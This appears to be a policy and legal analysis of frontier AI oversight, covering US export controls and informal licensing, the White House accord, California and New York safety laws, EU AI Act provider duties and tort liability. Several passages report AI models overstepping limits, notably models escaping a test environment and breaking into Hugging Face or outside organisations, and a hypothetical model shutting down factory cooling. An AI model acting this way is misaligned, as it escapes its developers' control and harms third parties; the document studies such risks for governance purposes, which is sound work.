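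The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Falsely advertising that independent experts had tested a model would be deceptive. Releasing a model with a dangerous flaw might be unfair if it caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The FTC normally acts after the event and generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can win an order that binds the company for years. It can also require companies to answer detailed questions even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing.

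The FTC's willingness to use these powers changes with the administration. According to AGORA's summary of the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration planned to review the agency's past actions. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI has postponed its own share sale, so it does not yet have the same duties. Public companies must also report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. But these duties depend on what matters to investors, so a company might not have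 to report that a model escaped its test environment if the escape cost the company nothing. A company that discloses a danger may also continue the work that creates it.

As a customer, the government can write testing or access terms into its contracts. Such terms normally bind only companies that want the business, but the Pentagon has gone further. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, this in effect barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic was challenging the decision in two federal courts when the events of the summer began.

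The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most relevant expertise of any federal body but the least power. It tests models for dangerous capabilities but cannot require developers to submit them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with it in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers may still have a reason to agree to voluntary tests, because the Commerce Department also decides whether they need export licences.

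### The summer of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws that hackers exploit. On June 2 Trump responded with Executive Order 14409. The order set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could work together on such flaws. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

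The order stated that it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security that to create one lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order did not do, or get Congress to pass a new one. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had created the framework for a workable system and should have made it compulsory.

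On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the public version). The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not quickly verify every user's nationality. Both became available again on July 1.

People disagreed about the government's motives. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is harsher and suggests that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

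Next, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had changed its plan for an open launch at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

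No published order had forced OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, which gave it good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 delay as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. Its author had argued from the start that the voluntary testing programme would be involuntary in practice.

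*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, also uses the term "de facto" licensing. A normal licensing system has published conditions, officials who decide whether to grant permission, and penalties for going ahead without it. American developers now faced officials and a credible penalty, but the public could not read the conditions. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covered, who had access to the framework itself, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

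Secrecy is a particular problem for coordination. A developer may accept a delay if it knows its rivals face the same one, but it can't know that without seeing the rules. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Even if this never happens, companies may suspect it and seek private favours instead of relying on common rules.

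### Could a developer fight such an order?

A developer could first argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency.

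The developer could reasonably argue that letting people abroad use a model does not "export" it. When someone in Paris uses Claude, the model's weights stay on a server and only text travels. Commerce has said in advisory opinions going back to 2009 that letting customers use software on a provider's computers is a service, not an export of that software. The government might reply that some of the text is controlled technology, such as instructions for breaking into a particular system. That would more easily justify restricting certain answers than restricting the whole model.

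A court might never reach this question. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually sue federal agencies, and that law's provisions on judicial review do not apply to most decisions made under the Export Control Reform Act. The developer could still claim that officials had acted entirely outside their authority, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. *Loper Bright* would therefore help a developer more against a new licensing rule under another statute than against the kind of action Anthropic faced.

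Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. The First Amendment rarely allows the government to require permission before someone speaks. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that export licensing of encryption source code violated this rule. The full court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its controls and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

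Weights have a weaker claim to being speech, since they consist of billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. These might resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censor to decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and required the court to rule promptly. Developers have no comparable assurance under an unpublished framework.

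The government's chances in court would also depend on its reasons for blocking a model. A short block on a model because it can break into hospital computers has a much better chance than a block over the political content of its answers. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand certain political content as a condition of release. Anthropic might also try to prove that the government had punished it for its public criticism, but it would need evidence of officials' motives.

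OpenAI would have had no formal order to challenge in June, but it could have cited *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers' suppliers lists of books it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful censorship although the commission could not ban anything itself. But a company that needs the same officials' approval for its next model will probably hesitate to sue them. OpenAI's delay also lasted only 12 days, and even an urgent appeal can take longer.

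Open-weight developers may be better protected, because releasing weights looks more like ordinary publication than selling access to a service does. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### The White House accord

The administration tried persuasion on September 29, 2026, when Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Trump published the document, which has one page of text and one of signatures, on Truth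 Social. The American Presidency Project, an online archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also carries it.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
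2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks use a similar arrangement. The accord would be a sensible set of common rules if somebody could enforce it, but nobody can, at least directly. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The text says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

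Two weeks before the signing, Karpf (2026) made the main objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's comparison of METR's evaluators with bank regulators. Regulators influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, but under the accord, an auditor who finds a dangerous weakness at a company reports it to that company's board.

The accord may have some indirect legal effect. The FTC could bring a deception case against a company that publicly promises independent audits and doesn't arrange them. Investors could also sue a listed company for misleading them if they could show that the false promise affected its share price. Both cases would rest on the false statement, so a company could avoid liability by openly withdrawing from the accord.

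The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The president's approval doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law, so the companies would still have to avoid discussing release dates.

### California and New York write rules

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That act, amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

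Both laws cover general-purpose models that a developer trains with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach this threshold in about 29 days. More efficient training can keep capable models below the threshold. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

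| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Published safety plan** | Large developers | Large developers |
| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
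| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Who can sue** | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its safety plan how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular dangers, such as expert help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report serious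 dangers.

The most useful provision may be the one that penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety plan. It makes a voluntary promise enforceable without the need to prove each party's losses, which is difficult with contracts between rivals. But the developer writes the plan and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. California's maximum penalty is also small. A firm that gained $2 billion by secretly cutting its tests short could pay it 2,000 times before losing money.

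Neither state can stop a release under these laws. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that provision. Each law applies to every large developer that does business in the state. The laws help the public and competitors see what each company is doing, but they do not limit the pace of development.

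Developers could challenge the reporting duties as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other contested categories. Facts about a product's dangers are much less political, so SB 53 should be easier to defend.

Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state law, is the larger threat. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Another attempt failed that autumn, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the constitution or a federal statute. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would weaken an argument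 that California burdens trade between states. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs even though nearly all the pork came from outside the state.

The White House and its allies in Congress tried again in June 2026 to pass a pre-emption statute, but none had passed by early December. Amodei wants any federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mowshowitz would accept pre-emption on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels, but for frontier safety he would allow at most a very narrow version, limited to what the federal law specifically covers.

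### Five proposals for Congress

In his November 30 essay, Amodei lists five elements that he thinks any federal law on frontier AI should contain. Stanton (2026) sets out each one in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Companies would first have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. SB 53 already requires some of this. The president could probably demand much of the rest under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but the next president could cancel it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, says companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory reporting with a power to investigate.

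Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Amodei wants a federal agency to have the power to block training and internal use as well as release, but no existing law gives an agency that power. Export controls stopped Fable for 19 days, but they cover foreigners' access and would do little about a dangerous model used only by a company's American staff.

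Amodei's third element would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The government could perhaps require this of its own suppliers, and the FTC could include something similar in a settlement with a company it had sued. Neither method would cover every frontier developer.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to impose this limit. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

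Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time a waiting period would gain. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself delayed it by 37 days if everyone followed it. The gain is modest because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two".

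The proposal would also need a test for which new models have "significantly greater capabilities" and must wait, and a way to monitor what a company's researchers are using. Embedded evaluators could help with the monitoring, so the two proposals work better together. A waiting period would be harder to challenge under the First Amendment than a ban on release, because it restricts how a company uses a tool internally and does not stop it from publishing anything.

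Finally, Amodei wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. This is the most direct form of pacing and the least developed of his proposals. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an agreement with China.

| Proposal | Nearest existing power | New federal statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and incident reports | State laws; the Defense Production Act's information power | Needed for a lasting national duty |
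| Compulsory testing and power to block | Export controls, for foreign access | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Procurement terms and FTC settlements, for some companies | Yes |
| Waiting period before a model helps build its successor | None that clearly fits | Yes |
| Limit on the industry's rate of progress | None that clearly fits | Yes |

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

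### The case against licensing

The power to block a model would amount to a licensing system, and many people who worry about AI still oppose one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that pre-vetting would give the executive branch immense leverage because officials could block a company's revenue. They might first ask for reasonable safety measures and later demand changes to the topics a model will discuss. The institute compares this with China, where the government decides which AI products people may use and what content those products may produce.

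Others, including the risk-analysis firm RANE, warn that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Licensing also tends to favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. Regulators may become too cautious if they get more blame for approving a model that causes a disaster than for holding back one that would have helped people.

The institute's worry about political leverage is serious, but events since June make it a weaker reason to do nothing. The government has gained much of that leverage through export controls and informal requests, without a licensing statute. Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy" in June. A statute could make the conditions public and give developers a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions only with mandatory disclosure, access to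 the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It mentions two pending bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

Congress could also decide what happens when the regulator is slow. For example, it could let a developer release its model after 30 days unless the agency had obtained a court order. Officials could not then block a release merely by failing to answer, but they would need enough skilled testers to finish in time, because otherwise a dangerous model would be released by default.

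## Who is responsible under the EU AI Act when many organisations build one model?

The European Union already has a regulator that can examine frontier models and take them off the EU market. In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluation and common standards. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had been European law since August 2025. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on one party, the "provider". If twelve organisations train a model together and other firms then change it, they need to know which of them is the provider.

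### What a provider owes

A provider develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere. Selling access online counts as placing a model on the market, as does using the model internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must write technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and give documentation to firms that build the model into products. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

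Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and their failure or misuse could do widespread harm. Providers must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable.

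A firm that only builds the model into a product has separate duties as the provider of an AI system. These duties depend on how the product is used, and are heavier for a tool that screens job applicants than for one that suggests recipes. But if the model's developer has explicitly excluded the EU and the firm brings the model there anyway, the firm also becomes the model's provider.

### Twelve organisations train a model

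The Act does not explain how to pick the provider from a group, but the Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. Under the guidelines, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider is typically the consortium or its coordinator, depending on the facts and the contracts. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

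Suppose twelve organisations train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the systemic-risk threshold. If they have formed a company that releases the model under its own name, that company would naturally be the provider. If they have only a contract and a lead partner, the provider is probably the lead partner. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run will pass the threshold, which could be before the run starts. The other organisations do not take on a provider's duties merely by supplying chips, data or researchers.

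The choice of coordinator also affects the possible fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. For a coordinator with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For a technology company with a turnover of €100 billion, it is €3 billion. The partners therefore have a reason to make their smallest member the coordinator. However, naming that member in a contract wouldn't settle who the provider is, because the Commission would also look at who actually developed and marketed the model.

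A small coordinator may not be able to do the job either. It needs the training records, money for testing and the authority to hold back a release. The Act does not oblige the other eleven organisations to provide any of these, so the consortium agreement has to. Who compensates people harmed by the model is a separate question, governed partly by the EU Product Liability Directive.

### Two firms modify it

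Suppose two firms separately train the finished model further, one with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the other with 0.5 × 10²⁵. Under the Commission's current wording, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute". The original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is 1 × 10²⁵ and only the first firm becomes a provider.

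| Organisation | Training compute | Role | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium or its coordinator | 3 × 10²⁵ | Provider of the original model | All the general and systemic-risk duties |
| First modifier | 1.2 × 10²⁵ (40% of the original) | Provider of the modified model | General duties for its changes only; systemic-risk duties in full |
| Second modifier | 0.5 × 10²⁵ (17% of the original) | Normally not a model provider | None, though it may have duties for a product built on the model |

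The first modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only its own changes and new data. But because the original model has systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission, then test, secure and monitor the modified model as if it had built all of it. This is hard for a firm that did not choose the original data. The documentation it receives from the consortium describes what the model can do and how to integrate it, but need not include all the consortium's safety research, so the firm should ask for that research in its licence.

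The second modifier can be sure it won't become a provider only if it knows how much compute the consortium used to train the model. Providers must tell the AI Office this figure, but they don't have to tell their customers. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk at one-third of 10²⁵, or about 0.33 × 10²⁵. The second modifier used 0.5 × 10²⁵, which is above that threshold, so it could become a provider if the consortium keeps its training compute secret.

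Even a disclosed figure may be imprecise, since the guidelines accept estimates within 30%. If the consortium had actually used 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ and the first modifier's compute would be below it.

Computing is also a poor measure of danger. A firm can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computing, and the result may be far more dangerous than a model that has had months of extra training in Finnish. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the underlying test in the guidelines is whether a modification leads to a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, adds that the Commission will assess this case by case and generally presume such a change above the one-third threshold. On that reading, the Commission could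 treat the firm that removed the safeguards as a provider. The Commission's FAQ is narrower and mentions only the one-third test. The Act does not address the point, so a court might have to choose between the two readings.

### Models that anyone can download

Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some duties. If the licence is genuinely free and the provider publishes the weights and details of the architecture, the provider does not have to write documentation for the AI Office or downstream firms, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. A licence that bans commercial use does not qualify, but one with proportionate safeguards against high-risk uses can.

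A consortium such as OpenEuroLLM could use these exemptions for smaller models, but the twelve organisations could not, because the exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. They would also find some duties harder to meet after an open release. The Commission could order them to withdraw the model, but nobody could retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

### What signing the Code changes

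The Act states the systemic-risk duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risk, send the AI Office a report on each model, and normally bring in independent evaluators.

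Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, and PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign.

Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the Code. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, and may get lower fines if they break the rules, but signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find them compliant. A company that does not sign must explain how it meets each duty by other means and should expect more questions.

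The Code also requires each provider to assign responsibility for risk within its organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A consortium could divide these among its members, for example by letting one organisation train the model and another check the safety work. It would need to ensure that the checker could see everything and did not depend on the trainer for money.

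### The AI Office's first four months

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can also fine a company for refusing an information request. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

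The office is small for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The office still prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, put the number of recipients at more than 30.

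The first serious cases concern accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A Claude model had also gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

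According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not fined any provider under these rules.

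The Act may not cover these accidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and several lawyers think this exemption applies to the two incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The argument is stronger for a model that the company already sells in Europe than for one it has never released.

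The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing and test results itself.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, left providers' basic duties in place but changed who supervises the products built on their models. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. It also gained powers to inspect the companies behind these systems. One office can therefore supervise both ChatGPT and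 the model it runs on. National authorities generally supervise smaller firms that build products on OpenAI's model, but by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body to contact.

The omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, a model's provider may have binding duties while a firm that uses the model to screen job applicants does not have to meet the high-risk rules.

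### Can the Act slow anyone down?

The Act is mainly a set of common rules, the most complete that frontier developers face. It supports joint development only by clarifying who answers to the regulator. The money and computers have to come from elsewhere, such as the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

The Act lets a developer exceed 10²⁵ operations as often as it likes, without waiting between models, if it carries out the extra duties. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). But providers do not need the Commission's approval before a release.

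The Code is somewhat stricter. Signatories promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This could stop a dangerous project, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious developer might stop where a rival would continue.

The Commission can also take action against a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order would apply to one model, and only in the EU. An American developer could keep selling that model at home and training the next one, although losing European customers would hurt its business.

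The Act probably could not impose Amodei's waiting period on a new model that a company has not released and uses only for research. The company would argue that it had never placed the model on the market.

Article 93 of the Act may offer a way around some of this. If the Commission is considering measures against a model with systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. It could accept similar commitments from several developers, such as 90 days of testing before each release. Each developer would make its commitment to the Commission, not to its rivals, but developers that had privately agreed on the 90 days beforehand could still face a case under Article 101 of the EU treaty. The commitments would have to address a particular systemic risk, so a general promise to improve models more slowly would probably not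 qualify.

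## Can lawsuits and insurance make each organisation answer for its part?

When the European Commission fines an AI company, the money goes to the EU budget and not to people harmed by the company's model. Victims normally have to sue for compensation. The prospect of paying them might also make developers more careful without a regulator's help. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggested that this prospect may be among the strongest incentives for preventing harm. But before awarding compensation, a court has to work out which organisations in the supply chain were at fault.

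### Four organisations and one accident

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a software firm, which trains it further to run cooling systems in factories and weakens a safeguard in the process. A cloud company hosts the modified model. An industrial group then uses it with too little supervision. The model shuts down cooling at several factories, and the resulting fires injure people and destroy homes, causing $10 billion of harm.

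The victims could sue for negligence. They would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $20 million test would have cut the chance of the fires by one percentage point, its expected benefit was $100 million, and a developer that skipped it was probably negligent.

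A developer that skips a test can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most other tugs had none either. Negligence law can therefore produce something like a common rule, but only after an accident and a trial.

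Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan. But negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss, so if the model had only halted production at the plants' customers, those customers might have recovered nothing. Victims may also need expensive experts to show what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, as it might if a driverless car ran a red light.

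Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, and for some defects the victim does not have to prove carelessness. No American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. A federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but the parties then agreed to settle. Florida's own suit against OpenAI may lead to a decision. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists two product liability counts among the suit's ten claims, alongside two for negligence. Even if Florida wins, product liability would not cover models that a company uses only internally, stolen models, or many open-weight releases, because it mainly applies to commercial sale and distribution.

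A few activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that those who carry them out must pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for putting advanced AI in this category. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to do this if they see AI as socially useful.

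Under any of these theories, the victims must also prove causation, which means showing that the fires would not have happened without a particular defendant's failure and that the harm was not too remote from it. The developer would blame the software firm for weakening the safeguard. The software firm would say that the developer's documentation never mentioned the danger. The cloud company would say that it only supplied computers, and the industrial group would say that it relied on everyone else. If a criminal had used the model to start the fires, the developer could add that a rival's model would have worked just as well.

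Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the four organisations could continue to blame one another.

### When the party most at fault cannot pay

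Suppose the court finds the software firm 60% at fault, the developer 25%, the industrial group 10% and the cloud company 5%. The software firm has $1 billion. The fires have ruined the industrial group, which has nothing left. The developer and the cloud company can pay whatever they owe.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole sum from any defendant, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. The table assumes that the two solvent companies divide the shortfall in proportion to their fault, 25 to 5.

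| | Share of the harm | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | $6 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Industrial group | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud company | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| **Victims receive** | | **$4 billion** | **$10 billion** |

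The victims lose $6 billion under the first rule and nothing under the second, but the second makes the developer and the cloud company pay three times their shares. That may seem unfair, but leaving the loss with people who did nothing wrong is hardly fairer. The second rule also gives rich companies a strong reason to supervise poor ones. A developer that might have to pay for its customers' mistakes will want to check their safeguards and make them buy insurance, or may stop licensing to small firms.

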